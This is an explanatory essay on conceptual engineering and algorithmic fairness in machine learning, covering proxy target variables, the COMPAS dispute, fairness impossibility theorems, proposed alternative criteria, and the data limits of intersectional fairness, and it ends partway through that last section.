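# When politically desirable concepts and computable concepts conflict in machine learning

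## What does it mean to engineer a concept for machine learning?

In machine learning, a program derives its own rules from examples. Hospitals use it to estimate which patients will fall seriously ill, lenders to predict who will repay, and courts to judge whether a defendant will reoffend before trial. The people who build and regulate these systems need concepts such as fairness, race, discrimination and privacy in a form that a computer can apply. Most of those concepts developed in law, politics and moral argument, where nobody had to express them as formulas.

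In *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning*, forthcoming in the journal *Synthese*, the philosophers Thomas Grote and Alice Huang describe a tension between a concept's sociopolitical desirability, which is how well it serves justified moral, legal or political aims, and its computational implementability, which is how readily it can be specified, measured and computed. One version of a concept may serve those aims very well even though every attempt to specify, measure or compute it fails, while another may be trivial to compute but carry little moral weight.

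Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra support to the patients with the greatest healthcare need, but its records have no column for need. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes how a data scientist might instead predict what each patient's care will cost. Cost is convenient because every bill is already a number. But a person who is ill and rarely sees a doctor, perhaps because the clinic is far away or their insurance is poor, costs very little. A model that predicted cost perfectly would put that person near the bottom of the list, even though the hospital cares about untreated need as well as treated need.

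### Explication and ameliorative analysis

Philosophers call the deliberate revision of concepts *conceptual engineering*. Conceptual engineers decide what a concept should be used for and revise it to serve that purpose better, whereas traditional conceptual analysts study what a word already means. On this approach, the hospital's purpose in having a concept of need matters far more than whether the English word "need" covers untreated illness.

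Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, practised a version of conceptual engineering that he called *explication*. It replaces a vague concept from everyday life or early science, the *explicandum*, with a more exact one, the *explicatum*, often a formal definition. Carnap's example was "fish". The everyday concept includes whales and dolphins, which differ from other sea animals in anatomy and ancestry. The narrower concept *Piscis*, which excludes these mammals, is more useful to zoologists. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap required an explicatum to resemble the explicandum, be exact, be fruitful (that is, help scientists to state general laws), and be as simple as the other three requirements allow. The resemblance can be fairly loose. Carnap accepted the exclusion of whales because far more is true of all *Pisces* than of everything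 that swims.

Sally Haslanger, a philosopher who works on gender and race, developed *ameliorative analysis*, a method in which one first decides which legitimate purposes a concept could serve and then defines it to serve them. When the purpose is to resist oppression, the definition should pick out whatever the oppression consists in, even if the result would surprise ordinary speakers. Haslanger's definition of "woman", for instance, refers to a subordinate social position.

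Explication and amelioration overlap, but explication leans towards formal notation and the sciences, and amelioration towards social theory. Veit and Browning (2026), in *Two Kinds of Conceptual Engineering*, sort projects by aim instead of method. Scientific revision is judged by norms such as explanatory power and measurability, and moral revision by values such as rights, wellbeing and justice. They think that treating explication as the source of computable concepts and amelioration as the source of desirable ones confuses method with purpose. To ameliorate is simply to improve, and a scientist can improve a concept for scientific ends using the steps Haslanger describes. One concept often has to meet both scientific and moral norms, and these can conflict.

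Their main example is animal welfare. Welfare scientists need a concept that they can measure and that is fundamental, rather than a stand-in for some other state. Legislators and consumers need a concept that tracks something morally important and identifies which beings have it. Farmers and their critics have long argued over sow stalls, the narrow crates that hold breeding pigs. People with different concepts of welfare have reached opposite verdicts on the stalls, each side convinced that it was measuring welfare.

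Veit and Browning test four candidates:

- Physical welfare, meaning bodily health and comfort, is easy to measure. But poor health seems to matter mainly because of how it feels to the animal, and plants and microbes have physical functioning too.
- Natural living, the view that an animal fares well when it behaves according to its nature, is popular with the public and does badly on both counts. Nobody has a good way to count natural behaviours or a strong account of why naturalness should matter morally.
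- Subjective welfare, the balance of good and bad experiences, has obvious moral importance. Some scientists doubt that anyone can measure it.
- Preference satisfaction also has moral appeal, and researchers can measure it by letting animals choose between options and seeing how hard they will work for one.

The subjective and preference concepts do best, and Veit and Browning think that one of them may be able to fill both roles, so the two demands do not always conflict. For subjective welfare, however, this depends on the premise that experiences leave traces in behaviour and physiology that an observer can detect, which some welfare scientists resist. Without that premise, the morally attractive concept is unmeasurable and the two demands conflict again.

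Veit and Browning expect scientific and moral aims to fit together less well for the concept of health. A purely biological concept of disease, based on dysfunction and reduced reproductive fitness, might class homosexuality as a pathology, and people could use that label to justify mistreatment. There are moral reasons to reject such a concept, however tidy it is. Moral pressure can also make a concept less useful to science. They cite the philosopher Ian Hacking's history of "child abuse", which began as the narrowly defined "battered child syndrome" and widened to cover more and more conduct that people judged vile. The concept gained moral force as it widened, but scientists could no longer generalize about the cases it covered.

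### What machine learning needs its concepts for

Computer scientists want more from a concept than measurability. Grote and Huang list five functions that "foundational" concepts serve in machine learning, meaning concepts like bias, generalization or fairness that come up regardless of the model or task. For each function, they give cases where an existing concept falls short.

Two of the functions are scientific. First, concepts *unify* different cases. The concept of a "loss function", the quantity that a program tries to make small during training, lets researchers study very different learning methods as instances of one thing. "Robustness" unifies poorly because some researchers use it to mean resistance to inputs that an attacker has subtly altered, while others use it to mean steady performance when the population changes. They can seem to contradict each other when they are discussing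 different properties. Second, concepts *explain*. The concept of a performative prediction, one that changes the outcome it predicts, explains why some models look accurate for a bad reason. If a crime forecast sends more police to a neighbourhood, the police will record more crime there, which makes the forecast look accurate.

A third function of concepts, in both science and engineering, is *guiding development*. The psychological concept of attention inspired the "attention" mechanism in today's language models, but theories of how attention works in the brain contributed hardly anything to it. Grote and Huang see little harm in such loose borrowing when it only inspires designs. They worry more when people use borrowed words to judge a system, as when a theory of justice is reduced to one statistical condition, which developers then treat as the whole of justice.

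The remaining two functions belong to engineering. Concepts *guide action* when they help a developer choose between models. "Interpretability" ought to do this by ruling out, in high-stakes settings, systems that nobody can understand, but the philosopher Maya Krishnan has argued that it bundles too many different properties to settle any choice. Concepts also serve *regulation*. European anti-discrimination law is deliberately general so that member states can fit it to their own institutions, but a developer who has to test a model for discrimination needs an exact statistic.

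A revision that helps a concept serve one function can make it worse at another, so Grote and Huang hold that any proposal must be made for a specific context. They focus on the trade-off between desirability and implementability. They give computation so much weight because machine learning practitioners can't use a revised concept until it has been *operationalized*, or turned into something that people can measure or compute. Their clearest example is fairness towards people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, where the richer concept is morally better but there is usually too little data to test it. They argue from a handful of cases like this one, which show that the trade-off occurs but give little evidence of how often. They also grant that a concept nobody can implement may still be worth having, since it can reveal what the mathematics leaves out.

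### Choosing a target variable

Grote and Huang set aside the concepts that belong to particular prediction tasks, such as creditworthiness or suitability for a job, but these are the concepts that developers have to revise most often. Köhler (2025), in *Good classification matters*, argues that conceptual engineering is already a core part of data scientists' work, because at every stage they must decide how to classify things and weigh reasons for classifying one way or another. For example, they must choose a *target variable*, the quantity that a model learns to predict. Some targets are already in the data, such as the star rating of a product review or whether a discharged patient returns to hospital within 30 days (*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, 2025). Others, such as a student's wellbeing or an applicant's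 prospects of being a good employee, are not in any dataset, so the developer needs a *proxy*, a measurable quantity to use in place of the real one. A developer who chooses cost as the proxy for healthcare need in effect decides what "need" will mean in the hospital that uses the model.

If Köhler is right, the decision deserves the kind of argument that philosophers give to definitions, but in practice it looks more like improvisation. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had built target variables. In textbook measurement, a researcher defines a concept such as mathematical proficiency, designs a test for it, and only then collects scores. The interviewees mostly had to work with data that someone had collected for another purpose. They tried one target, looked at the results, and swapped it for another or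 combined several outcomes into one. They judged targets by their validity, simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources they required.

Only validity concerns whether the target captures the concept. The other four criteria are matters of convenience or feasibility, and a target that fails on predictability may be replaced by one that the model predicts better. The interviews suggest that implementability often reshapes a concept during ordinary technical work, before anyone has framed the choice of target as a moral question. But fifteen interviews cannot establish how common this is across the industry, and some interviewees gave up projects when no available target was good enough.

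### Two senses of "implementation"

Philosophers and programmers both talk about implementing a concept, and they mean different things by it.

For philosophers, implementing a revised concept usually means getting people to adopt it, and they have a poor record of doing so. Landes (2025), in *Conceptual Engineering Should be Empirical*, contrasts astronomers' successful redefinition of "planet" in 2006 with countless proposals forgotten in academic journals. Landes recommends studying adoption with the methods of psychology, sociology and linguistics, since even the sound of a new term can affect whether it spreads. *Conceptual economics Contra conceptual engineering* (2026) goes further and rejects the picture of a designer who first builds a concept and then releases it. On that view, communities maintain concepts by continually using, contesting and policing them, and a philosopher who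 proposes a revision is one more participant in that process.

Grote and Huang are more hopeful about machine learning, where they think a few influential papers or a new textbook definition may be enough to change a concept. This is plausible for a technical term like "regularization", but less so for "fairness" or "discrimination", because judges, journalists and the public also use those words and don't read machine learning textbooks.

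For programmers, implementing a concept means getting a computer to apply it, or to test a model against it. This is the sense that matters for computational implementability. A concept can spread without being implemented in this sense, as "interpretability" did throughout the field without an agreed definition that a program could check. Conversely, a programmer can quickly code a new fairness measure that no one else will use. Implementing a concept can also help it spread. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and published a set of test problems with the definition. The tests became the basis of a million-dollar prize, and Grote and Huang credit them with spreading the definition through the field and beyond.

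### Six ways to be uncomputable

"It can't be implemented" may mean several things, and they call for different responses. For a computer to apply a concept, or to test a model against it, six conditions have to hold:

1. Someone has specified the concept. "Interpretability" fails here, since the word covers a loose collection of properties.
2. Its parts are jointly satisfiable. A concept of fairness that requires both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions for every group asks for things that, outside special cases, no model can deliver together.
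3. Developers can measure its inputs with *construct validity*, which is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it stands for. Cost of care is a precise measure with poor construct validity for healthcare need.
4. There are enough data. Five attributes with four possible values each define 1,024 groups, so a sample of 10,000 people contains fewer than ten per group on average.
5. The computation is feasible. A rule that protects every possible subset of a population is easy to state, but even 100 people form more than 10³⁰ subsets, and no computer could check them one at a time.
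6. The measure survives being optimized. A hospital that regulators grade on 30-day readmissions can improve its score by delaying returning patients until day 31, an instance of what economists call Goodhart's law.

When the parts of a concept contradict each other, the only remedy is to change the concept, which means choosing which part to give up. Spending more money on a larger sample won't remove the contradiction, and neither will a better algorithm, although a better algorithm can sometimes make an infeasible computation feasible.

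How a concept is specified has moral consequences. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, discuss the demand that a human remain in control of an autonomous weapon, so that someone is responsible for what it does. According to one well-known argument, no autonomous weapon can meet this demand if control means that a person can causally intervene in the outcome. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich proposes instead that a commander controls an outcome if it would occur given a certain order and would not occur without it. Engineers could build a weapon that meets this condition. Both readings are precise, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the weapon is acceptable. A critic may fairly ask whether the second has won favour because it is the better account of control or because engineers can satisfy it.

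Construct validity is also both a technical and a moral matter. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought the idea from the social sciences into the debate on algorithmic fairness in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), and Grote and Huang cite them for the claim that moral considerations affect the choice of a measure. We can't judge how well cost measures patients' need without a view about what patients need and are owed. So a measurement specialist who reports that a proxy is valid has usually also taken a position on the concept's purpose, even if the report doesn't mention it.

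### The basic measures of a classifier

Many of the disputes over fairness turn on a few statistics. They describe a *classifier*, a model that sorts cases into categories. In the simplest setting there are two. The *prediction* is what the model puts out, yes or no, and the *outcome* is what turns out to be the case. Suppose that a hospital's model predicts which of 1,000 patients will need intensive treatment in the coming year, and that a year later the results look like this:

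| | Needed treatment | Did not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted yes | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Model predicted no | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of the group that needed treatment, 200 of 1,000, or 20%. The *true positive rate* is the share of those who needed treatment whom the model flagged, 150 of 200, or 75%. The *false positive rate* is the share of those who did not need treatment whom the model flagged, 100 of 800, or 12.5%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who needed treatment, 150 of 250, or 60%.

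All of these figures depend on the outcome column recording what it is supposed to record. If the hospital had recorded high costs there and labeled them as need, the model's true positive rate would measure how well it finds expensive patients. Testing the model on new records would not reveal the problem, because those records would also have costs labeled as need.

The measures also respond differently to the base rate. With base rate *b*, true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR, the positive predictive value is

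PPV = (TPR × *b*) / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)).

Suppose a second hospital uses the same model with the same true and false positive rates, but 40% of its 1,000 patients will need treatment. The model now flags 300 of the 400 who need it and 75 of the 600 who do not, so the positive predictive value rises from 60% to 80%. The model is equally good at telling the two kinds of patient apart in both hospitals, but a doctor in the second has more reason to trust a flag.

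## Can all the fairness we want be had at once?

In the two hospitals the model made errors at the same rates, yet a flag was right 60% of the time in one and 80% of the time in the other. Suppose the two populations were racial groups and a flag could keep someone in jail. One person might call the model fair because the error rates match, and another might call it unfair because a flag is more likely to be wrong in one group than in the other. People have had roughly this argument since 2016, when it began over a tool called COMPAS.

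### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, developed by the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, without using their race. Officials in many parts of the United States consult the scores when deciding on bail, sentencing and parole. The news site ProPublica took scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, and checked who reoffended within two years. It treated scores above 4 as high risk. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

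Northpointe and several academics replied that ProPublica had applied the wrong *fairness criterion*, meaning the formal condition that a model must meet to count as fair. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out the criteria at issue:

- *Calibration* holds if people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend, whichever group they belong to.
- *Predictive parity* holds if the positive predictive value is the same in every group, so that the same share of the people rated high risk go on to reoffend.
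- *Equalized odds* holds if every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

Using ProPublica's data on 6,150 black and white defendants, Chouldechova found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at high-risk cutoffs of 4 or more. It failed equalized odds across the range of cutoffs, including the 7 that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

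A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. The label "high risk" covers scores from 5 to 10. If one group's high-risk members mostly score 5 or 6 and the other's mostly score 9 or 10, the label will be right more often in the second group, even though each score corresponds to the same risk in both.

Calibration appeals to whoever has to act on a score. If a 7 meant a 60% chance of reoffending for one group and 40% for another, a judge who wanted to be accurate would have a reason to consider the defendant's race along with the score. Equalized odds appeals more to defendants. Someone who won't reoffend can fairly object to a higher risk of being wrongly labeled than a person of another race who also won't reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the maxim of treating like cases alike doesn't settle the matter, because each side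 can invoke it. The two sides disagree about whether people are alike when they have the same score or when they go on to behave the same way.

### Why the criteria conflict

A short calculation shows that even a better tool from Northpointe couldn't meet all the criteria unless it never raised a false alarm.

The positive predictive value (PPV) fixes how many wrong flags come with each correct one. At a PPV of 80% there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones, which is the ratio (1 − PPV)/PPV. If a group has base rate *b* and true positive rate TPR, correct flags make up *b* × TPR of the group, so wrong flags make up *b* × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV. To get the false positive rate (FPR), divide by 1 − *b*, the share of the group who do not reoffend:

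FPR = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

This is Chouldechova's identity, and it is only a rearrangement of the formula for PPV. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, the last two terms match and the first does not, so the false positive rates have to differ. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV and a TPR of 80% in both:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
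|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged in all | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A developer can remove the disparity in the last row only by creating one in another measure. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 5% while keeping its PPV at 80%, the model would have to flag only 20% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 80% in the other group. If the developer instead found a more accurate model for the first group, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, equalized odds would hold, but 94% of flags would be correct in the first group and 80% in the second.

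In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If both groups had the same PPV and true positive rate, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. So a good part of ProPublica's finding follows from the predictive parity that Northpointe offered in its defence.

The error rates can still cause harm. Chouldechova works out what happens if defendants rated high-risk receive a stricter penalty. If a high-risk rating added ten months to a sentence in the example above, people who would not have reoffended would serve an average of two extra months in the first group and half a month in the second.

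### The general theorem and its exceptions

COMPAS produces scores, and a court need not turn them into a yes or no. Could a score avoid the conflict? Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that are probabilities and set three conditions:

1. Calibration within groups: in each group, of the people who receive a score of *v*, a share *v* reoffend. This is stricter than equal meaning across groups, since a score of 0.3 must also be correct as a probability.
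2. Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The second and third conditions together are a version of equalized odds for scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can meet all three conditions only if the data allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates. Perfect prediction means that for every combination of recorded features, either everyone with those features reoffends or no one does.

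In both exceptional cases, some assignment of scores meets the conditions. If prediction is perfect, that assignment gives each person a correct score of 0 or 1. If base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets the conditions. Those scores would be no use to a judge, but a more informative assignment may also exist.

The proof takes a few lines. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of people who do. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − *b*)*x* + *by* = *b*, which rearranges to

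*x* = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *y*).

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. In the group with a base rate of 50%, *x* equals 1 − *y*. In the group with a base rate of 20%, *x* equals a quarter of 1 − *y*. Both equations can be true only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means every score is correct.

The argument applies to a human judge's estimates as much as to a program's, and to methods that use race as much as to methods that ignore it. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, which shows that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

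The identity allows one more exception for yes-or-no predictions. If the PPV is 100%, the middle term is zero, and so is the false positive rate, whatever the base rate. A classifier that never flags anyone wrongly can therefore satisfy predictive parity and equalized odds together, even if it misses half the reoffenders in each group. It still fails the stricter calibration condition, because reoffenders make up a larger share of the unflagged people in the group with the higher base rate.

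### Which criteria fit together

Even if we can't satisfy every fairness criterion at once, we may be able to satisfy several. Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, checked every combination of seven criteria for yes-or-no predictions.

| Criterion | What has to be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of people who get a yes |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate |
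| Predictive equality | False positive rate |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value |
| False omission rate parity | Share of people given a no who have the outcome |
| Overall accuracy equality | Share of predictions that are correct |
| Treatment equality | Ratio of false negatives to false positives |

Equal opportunity and predictive equality together make up equalized odds. Defrance and De Bie call a combination possible if it leaves the numbers of right and wrong predictions some room to vary, over a real range of unequal base rates. By this standard all 21 pairs are possible. Of the 35 sets of three, only five are:

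- demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality
- equal opportunity, predictive equality and overall accuracy equality
- equal opportunity, predictive parity and treatment equality
- predictive equality, false omission rate parity and treatment equality
- predictive parity, false omission rate parity and overall accuracy equality

No four of the criteria can be satisfied together. Defrance and De Bie count twelve sets to which no further criterion can be added: the five possible sets of three and seven of the pairs. Equalized odds with predictive parity, the combination disputed in the COMPAS case, is among the thirty sets of three that fail. Their standard excludes a classifier that never flags anyone wrongly, because its number of false positives cannot vary.

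Fairness measures that can be satisfied together can still produce very unequal results. Predictive parity and predictive equality are both satisfied in the example above, where the model flags 80% of reoffenders in one group and 20% in the other. Defrance and De Bie find that on the COMPAS base rates, satisfying both would leave a large gap in accuracy between black and white defendants. They regard the choice among the possible sets of measures as an ethical one, though their results can narrow the options.

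The first set on the list needs an even bigger caveat. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, fits with equalized odds only if the predictions are independent of the outcomes. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach the same result by another route. The share of a group that gets a yes is

*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR = FPR + *b* × (TPR − FPR).

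If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups but *b* differs, the shares of each group that receive a positive prediction can match only when TPR equals FPR. The classifier is then no better than chance, because people without the outcome receive positive predictions just as often as people with it.

They illustrate this with an imaginary bank that selects mortgage applications for closer study. A third of its 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, but only a tenth of its 2,000 young workers. Three classifiers select the following shares, with experienced workers given before young workers in each cell:

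| | Repayers selected | Non-repayers selected | All selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| B | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| C | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |

Only A meets both criteria, and it is useless for predicting who will repay. B satisfies equalized odds but selects a larger share of experienced workers than of young ones. C selects equal shares of the two groups, but it accepts more young workers who won't repay to do so. Statistical parity is popular with regulators and auditors because they can check it without knowing who would have repaid. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry, recommend examining the base rates before anyone relies on statistical parity.

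### Comparing like with like

Several philosophers have tried to change the criteria instead of choosing among them. Beigang (2023) argues in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* that a technique called *matching* can be used to modify equalized odds and predictive parity so that they no longer conflict.

Researchers use matching to study causes when they can't run an experiment. To find out whether a drug works, they might compare patients who took it with patients of the same age, sex and medical history who didn't, so that age, for example, can't explain a difference between the two groups. Black and white defendants in Broward County also differ in age, charges and criminal records, so a gap in error rates between the whole groups may partly reflect those differences. The modified criteria instead require equality between matched groups, such as black and white defendants with similar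 ages, charges and records.

This could work because the conflict in the theorem arises only when base rates differ. If two matched groups are alike in everything that bears on reoffending, their base rates should be the same, and a model could then meet both criteria.

Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, describe an argument for a stronger conclusion, that under perfect matching a truly fair system would satisfy both criteria and a truly unfair one would fail both to the same extent. Equal base rates alone would not guarantee this. Suppose that half of each group reoffends. A model with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in one group, and 40% and 10% in the other, has a PPV of 80% in both, so it satisfies predictive parity but badly fails equalized odds. Matching rules out such a case only if it makes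 the groups alike in how the model treats them as well as in how often they reoffend.

Honenberger and colleagues tried matching on the COMPAS data. They took everyone facing a battery charge, sorted them into 18 subgroups by sex, age band and number of previous offences, and deleted records at random until each subgroup held as many black as white defendants. After matching, the combined gap between the races in true and false positive rates fell from 0.36 to 0.24, and the gap in PPV fell from 0.08 to 0.05. For theft charges, where they added records instead of deleting them, the combined gap fell from 0.30 to 0.17, but the PPV gap rose from 0.035 to 0.040. Black defendants still had the higher false positive rate in every sample.

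Matching brought the two measures closer together on real data but did not make them agree. Some of the improvement may also come from bias that the matching introduced rather than from a more precise comparison, and Honenberger and colleagues can't tell how much. When they drew matched pairs from the whole dataset, the share of people with more than one previous offence fell from 51% to 20% in one sample and rose to 75% in another, and they advise against using either sample.

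The method also relies on assumptions that are hard to check. It requires data on everything relevant, and the COMPAS data lack income, for example. It also assumes that the matched characteristics are not themselves products of unfairness. If police profiling has given black residents longer criminal records for the same conduct, then matching on those records pairs a black defendant with a white defendant who has offended more. The comparison will understate the unfairness because it leaves out the part already in the records.

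Whoever picks the variables therefore decides which differences between the groups may legitimately affect their treatment. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plecko and Bareinboim make a similar decision explicit for a different pair of criteria. They place statistical parity and predictive parity on one spectrum and connect them through the legal idea of business necessity, which excuses some group differences because an organization needs to consider them.

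Causal methods can also add conflicts. *Counterfactual fairness* roughly requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had they belonged to another group. Beigang proves in the same thesis that, under certain conditions, a model that satisfies this requirement must violate both equalized odds and predictive parity.

### Weakening calibration

Another strategy is to keep equalized odds and replace calibration with a weaker condition. The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed *Base Rate Tracking*, which requires the gap between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same for every group. A model may then rate one group as riskier than another only to the extent that the group is riskier. Calibration implies Base Rate Tracking, because it makes the gap zero for every group, but the reverse doesn't hold. If two groups with base rates of 2/3 and 1/3 have average scores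 of 5/6 and 1/2, the model overestimates both by 1/6, so it satisfies Base Rate Tracking but not calibration.

Replacing calibration with base rate tracking, the criterion Eva proposed, does not remove the conflict. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that base rate tracking and equalised odds can both hold only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. The same restriction applies to calibration and equalised odds.

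Call the average score of people without the outcome *f*, and let *g* be the average amount by which the scores of people with the outcome fall short of 1. A group's average score then exceeds its base rate by

*f* − *b* × (*f* + *g*).

Equalized odds makes *f* and *g* the same in every group, but unless both are zero, the expression still changes with *b*. If *f* and *g* are both 0.2, a group with a base rate of 50% has an average score equal to its base rate, while a group with a base rate of 20% has an average score 0.12 too high. The same error rates raise the average score, relative to the base rate, more in a low-risk group than in a high-risk group, which violates Base Rate Tracking. Stewart and colleagues also show that comparing ratios instead of differences doesn't remove the conflict.

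They mention that their proof does not rule out applying the criteria to different things. A court could require the underlying score to be calibrated, and require equal error rates only for the yes-or-no decisions it bases on that score.

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration in another way. Their criterion, *Spanning*, requires each group's base rate to lie between its members' lowest and highest scores. If a quarter of a group reoffends and everyone in it has a score above 0.25, the model overestimates the group as a whole and violates Spanning. Calibration implies Spanning, because a calibrated model's average score for a group equals the group's base rate, and an average lies between the lowest and highest values. Spanning escapes the impossibility proofs because it drops this equality. It requires only that the range of scores contain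 the base rate, and two groups with different base rates can share such a range.

In one of their examples, a model gives everyone a score of either 1/3 or 2/3. In the first group of three, one person reoffends and scores 2/3, while the other two score 1/3. In the second group of three, two people reoffend and score 2/3, while the third scores 1/3. The base rates are 1/3 and 2/3, so Spanning holds in both groups. Equalized odds also holds, because everyone who reoffends scores 2/3 and everyone else scores 1/3. The model isn't calibrated, since all the people who score 2/3 reoffend, not two-thirds of them. But it separates the people who reoffend from those who don't, and nobody in either group has much reason to complain.

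Another of their examples uses yes-or-no predictions:

| | Reoffend, flagged | Reoffend, not flagged | Do not reoffend, flagged | Do not reoffend, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The two groups' base rates of reoffending are 2/3 and 1/2. In both groups the model flags half of the reoffenders and nobody else, so equalized odds holds. A flag counts as a score of 1 and no flag as 0, so both base rates fall within the range of scores and Spanning holds. Predictive parity also happens to hold, because the model never flags anyone wrongly.

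But Spanning contributes little here. If a yes-or-no predictor gives at least one member of a group a yes and at least one a no, its range runs from 0 to 1, which includes every possible base rate. In any group with mixed outcomes, Spanning requires nothing more. In a town of 10,000 people where 500 will reoffend, a model that flagged 9,999 would satisfy Spanning.

Nielsen and Stewart reply to such worries that they propose Spanning as a necessary condition of fairness, not a sufficient one. A model that flagged nearly everyone in one town and hardly anyone in another would violate equalized odds, which they also treat as necessary. They argue that no general method can guarantee success in gaming both criteria together, because someone would have to know in advance who will reoffend to assign yeses and noes with exactly equal error rates.

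That is right about guarantees, but a lottery comes close. If a court flagged 30% of each group at random, and the groups were large, it would flag about 30% of reoffenders and 30% of everyone else in each, and both groups would include flagged and unflagged people. The bank's classifier A has exactly this pattern and meets both criteria. Predictive parity would exclude A, since a yes from A is right for a third of the experienced workers but only a tenth of the young ones. To exclude A without predictive parity, Nielsen and Stewart would need another condition, perhaps on accuracy, and they leave room for more conditions.

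They also argue that Spanning preserves an attractive ideal. A model that satisfied it for every way of dividing the population would have to be perfect, as would a model that was calibrated for every division. The proof uses groups of one person. A single person's lowest and highest scores are the same, so Spanning requires that score to be exactly right. But the criterion is strict there because the group is tiny, whereas the COMPAS dispute concerned thousands of people at a time.

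Beigang's redesign and Nielsen and Stewart's both achieve consistency by giving up part of what the original criteria demanded. A model with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in two groups with base rates of 50% and 20% satisfies equalized odds and Spanning. But its flags are right 80% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, so a judge who wants to be accurate still has a reason to look at the defendant's race. Predictive parity appealed to people because it removed that reason, and anyone who supported it on those grounds would need a further argument for accepting Spanning instead.

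## Why is fairness to intersectional groups so hard to verify?

The COMPAS dispute compared black and white defendants, two groups with thousands of members each. That comparison can't show how a tool treats young black women, for example. A model could satisfy a fairness criterion for race, sex and age separately and still treat them much worse than anyone else.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw found the same gap in American discrimination law. General Motors had hired no black women before 1964, and the black women it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a layoff based on seniority. When several of them sued, a federal court in Missouri held in 1976 that the company had not discriminated by sex, because it had employed white women throughout. The court also refused to let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in a single claim. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw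 (1989) blamed this on a "single-axis framework" that treats race and sex separately. She used the term *intersectionality* for the idea that black women can face discrimination that neither black men nor white women experience.

In another of Crenshaw's cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, small numbers also weakened the plaintiff's evidence. The court allowed her to use only statistics on black women, then observed that promoting just two more of them would have closed the promotion gap.

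*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example of how a classifier can pass single-axis tests. In a population divided evenly by race and sex, a classifier accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the black people and half of the white people, so it satisfies demographic parity for race and for sex, yet it rejects every black woman. Such a result can occur without anyone intending it. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) reports that on four real datasets, classifiers trained to be accurate and fair on single attributes were still substantially unfair to subgroups.

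### Too many groups, too few people

Verifying fairness to every intersectional group means testing every combination of attributes. With *n* yes-or-no attributes there are 2ⁿ combinations, so twenty attributes define more than a million groups, and many attributes have more than two values. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) arrives at 2,592 groups in a European example. In a dataset of 10,000 people, these groups would have fewer than four members on average.

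Groups also differ enormously in size. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, counted the people in each group in a US census dataset that researchers often use to test fairness methods:

| Attributes combined | Median group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14,719 | 9,216 |
| Gender and nationality | 5,195 | 963 |
| Gender, nationality and race | 172 | 5 |

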